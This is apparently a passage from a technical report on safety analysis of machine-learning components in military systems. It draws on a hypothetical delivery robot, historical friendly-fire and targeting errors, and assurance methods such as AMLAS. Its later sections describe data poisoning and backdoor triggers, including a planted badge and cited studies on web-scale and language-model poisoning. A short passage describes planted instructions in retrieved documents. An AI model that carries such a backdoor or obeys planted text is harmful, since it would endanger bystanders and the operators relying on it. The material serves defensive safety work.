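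Suppose the planning staff enter a switching distance of 150, meaning feet, and the robot's code reads it as metres. The network then takes over at more than three times the intended distance and searches more than ten times the area, which contains correspondingly more lookalikes. The comparison in the code and the network file are both correct. A reviewer who looked only for AI would not check the number or its units.

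The analyst should also ask what happens when the GPS position fluctuates around the switching distance. The robot could switch back and forth between the two steering methods several times a second, unless the designers make it stay with the new method once it has switched.

### When correct data is too old

Every element in a thread takes time, and the delays add up. Suppose a drone tracks a vehicle moving at 50 metres per second and sends its position to a weapon. The camera takes 0.05 seconds to deliver a picture, preprocessing takes 0.05, the network 0.15 and the radio link 0.15. The position is 0.4 seconds old when it reaches the weapon, and in that time the vehicle has moved

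50 metres per second × 0.4 seconds = 20 metres.

The network identified the right vehicle and located it correctly, but the weapon is aiming at a point 20 metres behind it, where there may be another car.

If the weapon's software knows the age of the data, it can correct for the 20 metres. A speed measurement that is wrong by 2 metres per second would still leave an error of 0.8 metres, and a driver who brakes at 5 metres per second squared would add ½ × 5 × 0.4², or 0.4 metres, for a total of at most 1.2 metres. But if a faulty clock makes the position appear new, the software makes no correction and the full 20-metre error remains. The clock is therefore a critical element, even though it has nothing to do with recognising vehicles.

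By the same calculation, if the weapon must aim within 5 metres of the vehicle, the unexplained age of the data can't exceed 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1 seconds. Testers should compare this design limit with the longest delay they can provoke under a full workload, because an average would understate the delay of the slowest pictures.

People on foot move much less, but they stand closer together. Suppose the recipient and a bystander are half a metre apart and walking towards each other at 1.4 metres per second each. After 0.4 seconds they have covered 1.12 metres between them, passed each other and are now about 0.6 metres apart. A robot that extends its arms towards the recipient's old position may offer the box to the bystander.

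### Six questions about corrupted interfaces

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend six questions about the interfaces that bring data to a learned component through messages, calls to other programs or database queries. They developed the questions for the mission planner, but the same questions suit the link between the robot's camera and its recognition network. That link might, for example, sometimes lose the infrared half of a picture.

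1. *Would the corruption create variations that the algorithm needs more training to handle?* Yes, because the network learned from complete pairs of colour and infrared pictures.
2. *If so, does the training data have to become significantly more complex, and does the way of gathering it change?* The developers need examples without infrared and perhaps a backup source, such as radar.
3. *Will the developers consider these variations when they choose the best algorithm?* The network that does best on complete pictures may do badly on incomplete ones, and the best balance between missed recipients and false alarms may change too.
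4. *Does the amount of training data have to increase significantly?* Probably, since the network has to learn each view of the recipient with and without infrared.
5. *Will it be hard to create or find enough examples of the corruption?* Not if the developers can blank out the infrared half of existing pictures. Recordings of real faults are scarcer.
6. *Is there confidence that the added data represents the real effects?* A blanked half is evenly black, whereas a failing link might deliver stripes or part of the previous picture.

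The last question is the most useful, because it is easy to produce thousands of artificial faults that don't resemble any real one. But all six are about teaching the model to cope with corruption. In this example, a few lines of conventional code could instead detect the missing half and keep the package locked until a complete picture arrives. Reviewers could check that code, but nobody could confirm that extra training had solved the problem.

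A "no" to the first question can also be falsely reassuring. If an interface delivers the wrong recipient's location in a valid format, no amount of training will help the network, but the error could kill someone. An analyst should first ask what harm the corrupted data could do and whether ordinary code could detect it.

Nagy and Sivapragasam partly cover this in a separate list of good practices. They ask whether the system filters out bad inputs, and whether anyone has defined what counts as "garbage". For the robots, garbage might include pictures more than 0.2 seconds old, pictures without their infrared half, and positions outside the mission area. They also ask how often the algorithm succeeds when its main inputs are missing and it has to rely on secondary ones. That question matters for the planner, which can estimate missing values and produce a plausible route from them.

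### Data that staff load before a mission

Besides sensor readings and parts of a model, inputs include the maps, waypoints, target lists and identification codes that staff load before a mission, often after reviewers have approved the software. The robots need waypoints, an arrival time and the recipient's expected location. If somebody enters an old address, the robot may search for the recipient among strangers even though every component works as designed.

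The analyst asks where each item came from, how old it is, what independent source it was checked against, and when it stops being valid. A map may need rechecking after a building project, and an identification code may expire overnight. The software can enforce some of these checks, for example by refusing an expired mission file.

Identification codes need special care because a system can misinterpret a missing reply. MIT Technology Review describes how the Patriot air defence system exchanges coded signals with friendly planes to tell them from hostile ones. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the aircraft may have a broken transponder, an expired code or poor reception. The analyst should check whether any rule in the thread classifies an aircraft as hostile because it did not reply.

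### Prompts, retrieved documents and tools

A language model's output depends heavily on text that other software assembles when the model is used. Suppose the planning staff use one to fill in the robots' mission file. The model receives a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the planner's request, and documents that a search program retrieved. It may also call tools, which are other programs that, for instance, look up an address or write to the file. All of these belong in the thread.

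Changing one sentence in the standing instructions can alter the output even though the model file stays the same, so the instructions need version control like any other critical software. The age and origin of retrieved documents need checking, as they do for a map. If the search returns the recipient's former address, the model may copy it. If the documents are too long, the software may cut off the page with the correction. An opponent could also plant a sentence in a document, and the model could follow that sentence as an instruction.

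When a model uses tools, the analyst has to look at what the model can do as well as what it reads. An address tool can supply a wrong location, but somebody still has to enter it in the mission file. If the model can write to that file itself and nobody checks the result, the robots will receive the wrong address.

A model that chooses its own tools also lacks the predefined control flow that the Air Force's traditional methods depend on. The analyst cannot read the sequence of steps from the code, and tests may not have produced every possible sequence. The trace must therefore include every tool the model can call, which is a good reason to keep the list short. For each run, the software should save the exact prompt, documents, tool calls and model version. Without that record, investigators may not be able to work out how a wrong address got into the file, especially if a supplier hosts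 the model and has since replaced it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined how the Patriot performed in the 2003 war in Iraq. In two incidents, Patriot units fired at friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

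On 23 March, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait hit the first aircraft, a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), citing the RAF's inquiry, reported that the battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe system had failed. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18.

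A backward trace starts with the launch. The Defense Science Board found that the launch procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The software relied on radar data to classify the aircraft and on a reply to the identification signal to correct a misclassification. Other radars might have revealed the error, but the data links and the means of matching their tracks were inadequate. Some batteries were only weakly connected even to their own battalion headquarters.

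The identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises before the war. A missing reply was therefore a likely error, and it was the only other error needed for a wrong classification to threaten a friendly crew. Under the marking rule, both the classification software and the aircraft's transponder were critical elements. The transponder was not part of the Patriot, so an analyst who examined only the battery's own equipment would have missed it.

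The operating conditions made even rare errors dangerous. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units in the area, the Defense Science Board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If the thread failed in one sighting per million, three million sightings would produce three incidents.

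The Board's public summary mentions no learned model, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* lists the F/A-18 shootdown as an AI incident. According to the summary, investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. The full report is classified.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. The strike involved no learned model.

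In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) traced the error to the conversion of a street address into a position. An intelligence officer had the right address for the target headquarters, but none of the officer's three maps showed it. The officer used a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), the officer worked from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. A mapping agency then produced coordinates for the wrong building, and the bombs hit those coordinates.

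The check for protected buildings should have caught the error, but the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still had the old site, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times, yet nobody had entered its address in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention.

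Military reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database, but the entry they used came from the same mapping analyst who had worked on the target, so the comparison could only confirm that the numbers matched. The robots could have the same problem. If the planner and the switching function both take the recipient's location from one record, their agreement does not show that the location is correct.

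In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, deputy defence secretary Hamre (1999) described how information was lost between the stages. The target file did not include how the officer had located the building, and senior officers normally assumed that positions were correct. Hamre believed they would have questioned this one if they had known the method. He suggested including the method in each file, with higher standards for city office buildings than for distinctive sites such as oil refineries.

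Hamre also noted that this was the only such misidentification among some 900 targets. The process was usually that good, which helps to explain why nobody looked harder. A location in a robot's mission file should likewise come with its source and likely error, so that the people and software downstream can tell a surveyed position from a guess.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them, though nobody died. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training, a crew that did not challenge decisions forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group of ships.

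Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that for weeks the data link between ships and aircraft had also been deteriorating and the identification system had repeatedly failed, and that the strike group had done essentially nothing about the identification faults. Task & Purpose also reported deficiencies in the ship's system for locating friendly forces. The Patriot crews had problems with much the same elements in 2003.

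Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators still criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the commanding officer, whose decision went against the available information taken as a whole. In the published findings, investigators did not attribute the error to a learned model.

AI may have played a part in a far deadlier case. On 28 February 2026, American missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The details below come from unnamed officials and may change.

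According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the target record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite pictures had shown changes for almost a decade. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old record into Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to combine more than 150 data inputs. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes.

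Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that commanders approved strikes anyway. If so, faster software was only part of the problem, because commanders also overrode a warning. The error described in these accounts is an old record, as in Belgrade, and none of them identifies a wrong output from a learned model.

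Some of the personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company reportedly added a feature that looks for such problems. Before the war, an analyst tracing the target record would have had to write down who or what checked its age, and the operators and the supplier would have given different answers.

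## Tracing the data and components that shaped the model

The run-time trace of the robots' recognition function leads to a model file. Errors in its weights usually come from development, so the analyst follows the file back through its training run, data and labels to the cameras and simulators that produced the pictures.

This part of the trace depends far more on records. An engineer can take a suspect camera off the robot and test it, but nobody can pick out the weights that came from one mislabelled photograph, because each training step slightly changes nearly all of them. If developers kept the photographs, they can remove the suspect ones, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears; otherwise they may never find out whether the photographs caused it. Because training involves chance, they need several runs before they can attribute the change to the photographs.

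### From the model file back to the sensors

The analyst first confirms that the file on the robot is the one the developers tested. This is easy to do with a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. If the file's hash matches the one in the training log, the analyst knows which run produced the file and can look up that run's settings, data and starting point.

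The errors in the table are examples of what each element could contribute to the recognition network.

| Element | Error it can plant | How the error shows in operation | Record that proves its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and settings | The loss function penalises a missed recipient more than a wrong one | The robot offers its package too readily | Log with code version, settings, random seed and the hash of the resulting file |
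| Pretrained base model | It learned to identify people partly by their clothes | The robot walks up to anyone in a similar coat | Supplier, version and hash, with the supplier's account of the data |
| Training set | It contains few lookalikes | Strangers with a similar profile get high scores | Version of the set, with the source and date of each picture |
| Validation set, which developers use to compare settings | All its pictures show daylight, so the developers pick a setting that works badly at night | Mistakes increase after dark | List of the pictures and of the decisions that rested on them |
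| Test set | It contains near-copies of training pictures | The robot errs far more often than the test report predicts | Date on which someone set the pictures aside, and who has had access since |
| Labels | A labeller confuses the recipient with his brother | The robot accepts the brother with a high score | Labeller, instructions, date and any disagreement for each label |
| Simulator | Its rain blurs the whole picture evenly | Mistakes increase in real rain, which leaves drops on the lens | Version, settings and a comparison with real pictures |
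| Collection sensor | The camera was sharper than the robot's | Scores are unreliable at long range | Camera model, calibration and unprocessed pictures |

An average label error rate can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs, or 2 percent, are mislabeled. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the correct labels will mostly outweigh them. But if all 200 show the brother, and the set has only 250 pictures of him, then 80 percent of his pictures train the network to identify him as the recipient. A single photograph seldom changes the outcome, so an analyst can apply the rule for marking critical elements to groups of pictures like these.

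Testing won't reveal the mistake if the same labeller also worked on the test set. A network that accepts the brother is then marked correct, so learning the error more thoroughly raises its score. A simulator that supplies both training and test pictures causes the same problem, because the network is neither trained nor tested on real rain. At least part of the test set therefore needs different labellers and a different source.

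### How much synthetic pictures can teach

Most of the recognition network's training images are synthetic. Nagy says unrealistic background noise in such data is a main cause of poor performance after deployment, but he gives no measurements.

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay et al., 2018) measured the effect on a more ordinary task, detecting cars in real street scenes. A detector trained on 100,000 artificial pictures with deliberately random colours, lighting and objects scored about 78 percent for average precision, which falls with both missed cars and false detections. A detector trained only on 6,000 real pictures scored about 96 percent, and one trained on the artificial pictures and then the real ones scored above 98 percent, so the artificial pictures were useful mainly as preparation for real ones.

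More synthetic pictures don't necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (Fan et al., 2023) compared how much image classifiers improved as they were trained on more real photographs or more pictures from text-to-image generators. The generated pictures helped much less, mainly because the generators could not depict some of the required objects properly. Neither study involved telling one person from a lookalike, which depends on finer details than finding a car.

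The robots' developers have a limited number of real pictures, which they can use to train the network or to test it. Training on them would probably improve the network, but Nagy recommends giving testing priority when live data is scarce, and possibly reserving all of it for testing. Suppose there are 900 real pictures. If the developers test the network on all 900 and it makes no mistakes, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that its error rate on similar pictures is below about 3 ÷ 900, or 0.33 percent. If they train on 600 and the network makes no mistakes on the remaining 300, they can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent.

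For a function that can kill, the stronger test is worth more than a probable improvement that nobody can confirm. The calculation also assumes the pictures are independent. If all 300 come from one recording of one walk, they are hardly better than a few separate pictures.

### The three training-data modalities

Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior during Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, classifies training data by how the corresponding live data will reach the model. He uses "attribute" to mean a piece of information the model learns from, such as a vehicle's speed or the shape of a nose.

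- In modality 1, several sources each supply one or more attributes. The mission planner works this way, with data from sensors, communication links and staff.
- In modality 2, one source contains many attributes, as a photograph of a face does.
- Modality 3 combines the two. The recognition network would be in this group if it used a separate radar's distance reading along with the camera pictures.

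The faults that training data has to reproduce depend on the modality. When a weather sensor fails, the planner loses only a value or two, so developers can imitate the fault by deleting those values. A dirty lens damages a picture in a less orderly way. In modality 3, a blurred picture may arrive together with a missing radar reading, and Nagy considers such data the hardest to produce realistically.

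He also distinguishes missing data from sparse data. Data is missing when the equipment that should supply it fails. For example, if a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, the software discards the reading and leaves the field blank. Sparse data comes from equipment that works but has nothing to report, such as a radar that finds no target, and the field usually contains a zero.

The Navy's software treated a broken radar and a working radar that found nothing the same way, as no input. This loses information, because a working radar that finds nothing is some evidence that the road is clear. A zero can also be a real measurement, such as the speed of a parked truck, and a planner that learned to ignore zeros might route the robots into the truck. The training records should therefore state what a zero means for each attribute.

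### How many cases 15,000 samples can cover

If each of the model selector's 17 attributes could be present or missing in any combination, there would be 131,072 possible patterns, and its 15,000 training cases would cover at most about 11.4 percent of them. If the patterns were drawn at random, some would repeat, and the expected coverage would be 10.8 percent.

That figure is only an illustration, and it doesn't mean that the real planner missed 89 percent of what it needed. The selector's five classes correspond to stages of the delivery such as loading the trucks or walking to the recipient. In Nagy's design, three of the classes use ten attributes each and two use eleven, so there are at most

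3 × 2¹⁰ + 2 × 2¹¹ = 7,168

patterns to cover, and 15,000 cases could include each one twice. Nagy himself arrives at 9,580 patterns, but his count must contain duplicates. It includes 3,384 for a class with eleven attributes, which can have only 2,048.

Some patterns of missing attributes are also much more likely than others. If no more than two of the 17 attributes are ever missing at once, only 154 patterns are possible, and 15,000 cases provide about 97 examples of each. But a broken radio link might remove six attributes together. A simulation that drops each attribute independently one time in ten would produce that exact pattern about once in three million cases. Developers therefore need to know which attributes share a source before deciding what to simulate.

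Covering every pattern would still not cover every situation, because the same pattern can include a speed of 1 metre per second or 30. Nagy points out that the number of combinations becomes infinite once attributes can take any real value. A claim of "complete coverage" means little unless the developer states what was counted.

### Ranking the attributes

Since no training set can include everything, Nagy groups attributes by importance. Primary attributes are those the model should normally receive, secondary ones serve as a backup, and tertiary ones are less important still. For the recognition network, the line of the nose and chin might be primary, the person's build secondary and the surroundings tertiary. Nagy wants primary attributes to appear in more of the training examples than secondary ones, and secondary ones in more than tertiary ones.

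The risk of using a backup depends on the function. A planner that loses its weather sensor can use a forecast. If the robot can't see the recipient's profile, it has to rely on build and surroundings, which match many more people, including anyone of the right height in the recipient's doorway. Nagy describes a similar trade-off for a phone that fails to recognise its owner in a headband, where teaching it to accept the headband may also make it easier to fool. For the robots, keeping the package locked until the profile is visible is probably safer than teaching the network to manage without it.

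Nagy proposes two measurements of the finished training set. One of them, the Training Set Alignment Test, compares the attributes' ranking by importance in the requirements with their ranking by frequency in the data. Scores go up to 100 percent, and Nagy recommends rejecting anything below 50 percent. In the Navy team's experimental version of the system, which it called the sandbox, the class for loading the trucks scored 80 percent.

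The other measurement, Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n), compares the share of a class's attributes that are primary with the share of its training examples devoted to those primary attributes. The program marks zones on a chart in advance and checks which zone each class falls in. In the sandbox, two classes were in the green zone, two in yellow and one in red. A class in the red zone needs the most evidence, including an explanation of how someone or something will supervise the algorithm when the unexpected happens.

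Both measurements can show that a training set underrepresents the most important attributes, and a reviewer can repeat them without understanding the network. But they count how often an attribute occurs and ignore how realistically it is shown. If every picture shows the recipient's nose under the same artificial light, the nose still ranks first. Nagy also doesn't report any comparison showing that models with higher scores made fewer mistakes, so the 50 percent limit is a matter of judgement.

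### The 14 tasks and the development plan

The two measurements are tasks 5 and 6 of the 14 that Nagy recommends. The table shows the stages in which developers carry out each task at the most demanding of his five levels.

| Task | Requirements | Architecture | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function is an AI Type | × | | | | |
| 2. Justify the use of AI | × | | | | |
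| 3. Justify its autonomy | × | | | | |
| 4. Discuss good practice in AI development | × | × | | | × |
| 5. Run the Training Set Alignment Test | × | × | | × | |
| 6. Compare the attribute ratios (StAR-n) | × | × | | × | |
| 7. Discuss how to generate or collect the data | × | × | | × | |
| 8. Set random test data aside before developers use any | × | | | | × |
| 9. Set targets for missing and sparse data, and compare the results | × | | × | | × |
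| 10. Count how often the model confuses each class with another | | | × | | × |
| 11. Measure the trade-off between missed and false detections | | | × | × | × |
| 12. Find a balance between too simple a model and an overfitted one | | | × | | |
| 13. Analyse the hazards of the subsystem | | | × | × | × |
| 14. Discuss good practice in designing the algorithm | | | × | × | × |

Level 2 omits the code stage, level 3 also omits design, and the lowest levels, 4 and 5, keep only requirements and testing. This scheme closely follows the analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for each software criticality index.

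For a learned model, the pattern can remove a useful check on the training data. Nagy places the measurement of the finished training set in the code stage, because the data determines the weights. At level 2, the developers still rank the attributes, but no remaining stage requires them to run tasks 5 and 6 on the finished data. If adding an operator and a coded lock to the robots lowers the recognition function's index from 1 to 2, the program could drop this check along with the infeasible code analysis. It should keep the check, which is feasible and concerns the most likely source of error.

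Nagy turns the first nine tasks into an AI Development Plan, a set of five documents that a contract can require. The justification report covers the first three tasks. A best-practices report describes the modality and how the data fits the mission, and a measurement report contains the two tests of the training set. A test readiness report shows that testers have data no developer has seen. The last document is a set of tables with targets for missing and sparse data, success rates, and the balance between classes. Developers later add the actual figures to these tables.

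The targets are the most useful part, because they commit the developers before the results are known. For example, the requirements might specify that 15 percent of the training pictures must show heavy rain and that the network must recognise the recipient in a given share of them. Nagy insists that these ratios not be left to the developer or to chance. But he gives no method for choosing them, and a program could fully meet a target that was badly chosen.

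### Deriving data requirements from safety requirements

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, starts with what the whole system must do to be safe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using the example of a self-driving car that has to detect stop signs. Each stage adds to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

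In stage 1, engineers define the component's job, the system around it and its environment, and work out what the component must achieve whatever technology it uses. They derive three requirements from the car's speed, its braking distance and the number of pictures it takes of each sign. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

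Stage 2 translates these requirements into terms developers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction.

Only in stage 3 do the engineers decide what data they need. Paterson and colleagues group the requirements under four properties:

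- *Relevance.* The pictures must resemble those from the car's own camera and show British signs.
- *Accuracy.* Each box that a labeller draws must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.
- *Balance.* Every kind of sign must appear equally often.
- *Completeness.* The data must include each viable combination of the conditions from stage 2.

The last requirement is demanding because the ranges in the example allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations, although some may be impossible in practice. The engineers then check the data they have. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that British roads don't use. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. A data generation log records these decisions and the reasons for them.

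In stage 4, the developers train the model and record every choice of model and setting in a second log, including the decision to start from a network that had been used on a self-driving truck. They compare the candidate models on internal test data and select one. In stage 5, people independent of the developers test the selected model on separate data chosen to include more of the difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog. Stage 6 checks whether the model still meets the safety requirements once installed in the car.

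Applying AMLAS to the robots would produce requirements that the Navy's measurements don't. The engineers might turn "offer the package to nobody but the recipient" into a maximum rate of wrong identifications among people with a similar profile. The training data would then have to include many such people, photographed with the robot's own camera in rain and at night. A training set with no such people could still score high on the Training Set Alignment Test.

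Requirements can also lose part of their meaning when they are translated from one stage to the next. A detector might reach a combined score of 0.90 by placing signs very precisely while reporting too many false ones, so Paterson and colleagues require evidence that any detector with that score meets all three original requirements. Similarly, if the engineers average the figure of 95 percent of frames over all signs, a detector that never detects one sign in twenty could pass. When the example's developers found too few pictures of some wildlife warnings, they merged those signs into one class, which balanced the data but left a detector that can't tell the warnings apart.

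Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has been applied in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects. Their stop-sign case illustrates the method but doesn't measure whether it prevents accidents. They developed AMLAS mainly for conventional learned models rather than large language models, whose developers cannot list the relevant conditions as neatly.

### Learning assurance in civil aviation

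Civil aviation is moving in the same direction. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, regulators assessing a learned model have to examine its training data and validation methods as well as the software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the process that produces this evidence "learning assurance." Like AMLAS, it ties data requirements to operating conditions and keeps the final test data separate.

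SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation electronics, are jointly writing the industry's planned standard. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee began work in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September of that year, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard may not have been published on schedule, so a program should check both catalogues before citing it in a contract. EUROCAE plans to publish a document of supporting information in June 2027.

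EASA's rules are not final either. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the guidance that preceded the rules.

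A developer could use the aviation approach now for the robots' recognition network, which learned from labelled pictures, but would find less help with the timing component, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, is based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, but the guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until Issue 03. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, also for June 2027.

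Each of these documents binds a military program only if the program's airworthiness authority or contract adopts it. AMLAS is easier to adopt today because it is complete and its argument patterns are public. The aviation standard will have the advantage that certification authorities helped write it.

### Base models and poisoned data

Nagy and Sivapragasam report that the robots' developer was considering transfer learning, which means starting from a pre-trained network. This suits a project with few real pictures, because the network can already distinguish edges, shapes and faces. However, the finished network may also retain what the base model learned from data the developer never saw. If that data contained few faces from one ethnic group, for example, the network may misidentify members of that group more often, even if the project's own pictures are balanced.

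An attacker can also plant errors in the data, which is known as data poisoning. Suppose someone adds photographs of various people wearing a small green badge, all labelled as the recipient. The network may learn to accept anyone who wears the badge. It still performs normally on everyone else, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem unless a tester happens to wear a green badge.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could alter a model's training data. Large image collections often consist of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images later. When the owner of a website lets its name expire, somebody else can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. The paper calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of a collection of 400 million images, or 40,000 images. A developer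 can detect such a swap if the collection includes a hash of each original image.

Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, which made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. These documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

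The experiment gives reason not to assume that a huge data set dilutes a few bad examples. It doesn't show that 250 pictures would make a robot accept a badge, since the models processed text and the planted behaviour was simple. It also doesn't show that the effect would survive all the further training that commercial models receive.

Separating attacks from accidental errors makes little sense when tracing data, although Nagy's 2021 research left out attacks on AI because safety work on naval weapons had not typically covered them. A mislabelled photograph can lead to the same bystander's death whether the labeller was tired or hostile, and the analyst needs the same record of where the photograph came from. Intent matters more when choosing tests, since an attacker will select an error that random sampling is unlikely to find.

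### Bills of materials, and where the trace breaks

A bill of materials for a model lists the components that went into it, much as a software bill of materials lists the libraries in a program. Two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for learned models and data sets. The SPDX fields include the sensor that collected the data and known biases. The following table shows what the robots' developers could enter and what might still be unknown.

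| Component | What the developers can record | Where the trace may break |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Version, hash, training run and test results | A developer adjusted the file after the logged run |
| Base model | Supplier, version and hash | The supplier keeps its training data secret |
| Real pictures | Place, date, camera and permission to use them | Someone shrank the pictures and deleted the originals |
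| Synthetic pictures | Simulator version, settings and random seed | The artificial people come from a purchased library of unknown origin |
| Labels | Labelling company, instructions and date | Only the final labels survive |
| Training software | Versions of the libraries and preprocessing code | Someone cleaned the data by hand and kept no notes |

The list's reliability depends on the people who fill it in. A hash can prove that a picture has not changed since a certain date, but not that it shows the recipient. Nagy suggests recording who handled the test data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter, but this has the same limitation. A blockchain could help when many organisations contribute data and don't fully trust one another. Within a single program, a protected log with hashes would probably do the same job with less effort.

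Commercial base models are the most serious gap in tracing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company assembled the training data. A program that builds on such a model can record the supplier's name and the version, but it can't check the data for bias or poisoning. It also can't rule out that the model was trained on pictures or documents from the program's own test set, which would inflate the test results.

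The developers can ask the supplier for a confidential inspection by an independent reviewer. If the supplier refuses, they should write "unknown" in the bill of materials instead of leaving the field blank, and test the system on data they collected after the base model's release. They could also train a smaller network on data they can trace. It might recognise fewer recipients, which is acceptable if a missed recipient only means that the package is returned. The choice is harder for a system that warns a ship of incoming missiles, because a missed detection can also be fatal.

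Label history is often lost because data sets usually keep only the majority's answer. If two of three people label a blurred picture "recipient" and the third disagrees, the data set records "recipient", and the label looks as certain as one for a clear picture. If the labelling company later corrects its instructions, nobody can tell which labels followed the old version. Recording every vote with its date takes almost no effort during labelling, but it is practically impossible to reconstruct that record afterwards.

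If the history is gone, the program can have new labellers examine a random sample without seeing the old labels. In the set of 10,000 photographs with 200 wrong labels, a sample of 500 would contain about ten mislabelled photographs. If the labellers have been told that the recipient has a brother, they could then notice that all ten show him.

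## Grading the monitors, fallbacks and human checks

A component that a program relies on to catch an AI error is itself safety-critical under the Department of Defense's test for items. Suppose a program adds the remote operator and the coded lock to the robots and, because of them, raises the recognition function's index from 1 to 2, which is less demanding. If the lock then opens for anyone, or the operator approves every picture, the robots are as dangerous as before, and the program has analyzed the network less.

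To grade such a check, the analyst can assume the AI has already made its error and ask what else would prevent a death if the check also failed. If the robot is offering its package to a stranger and the lock fails, only the operator can still prevent a death. The lock's software therefore falls in category 2 with an index of 1. This is a demanding requirement for a lock, but ordinary code can meet it.

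The check also needs its own function thread. The lock's thread includes the keypad, the stored code, the battery, the fastening and the staff who load the code. The analyst compares this thread with the recognition network's thread and marks every element they share, since an error in a shared element could cause both the network and its check to fail.

A check can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. A lock that wrongly stays shut only spoils a delivery, but an automatic system that pulls a fighter sharply upwards unnecessarily could injure the pilot. The hazard table should include both failures to act and unnecessary actions.

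### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple system that engineers can verify supervises a complex one that they can't. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues a command. A monitor checks whether the command would break a stated limit, and if so, a simpler controller takes over or changes the command. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave.

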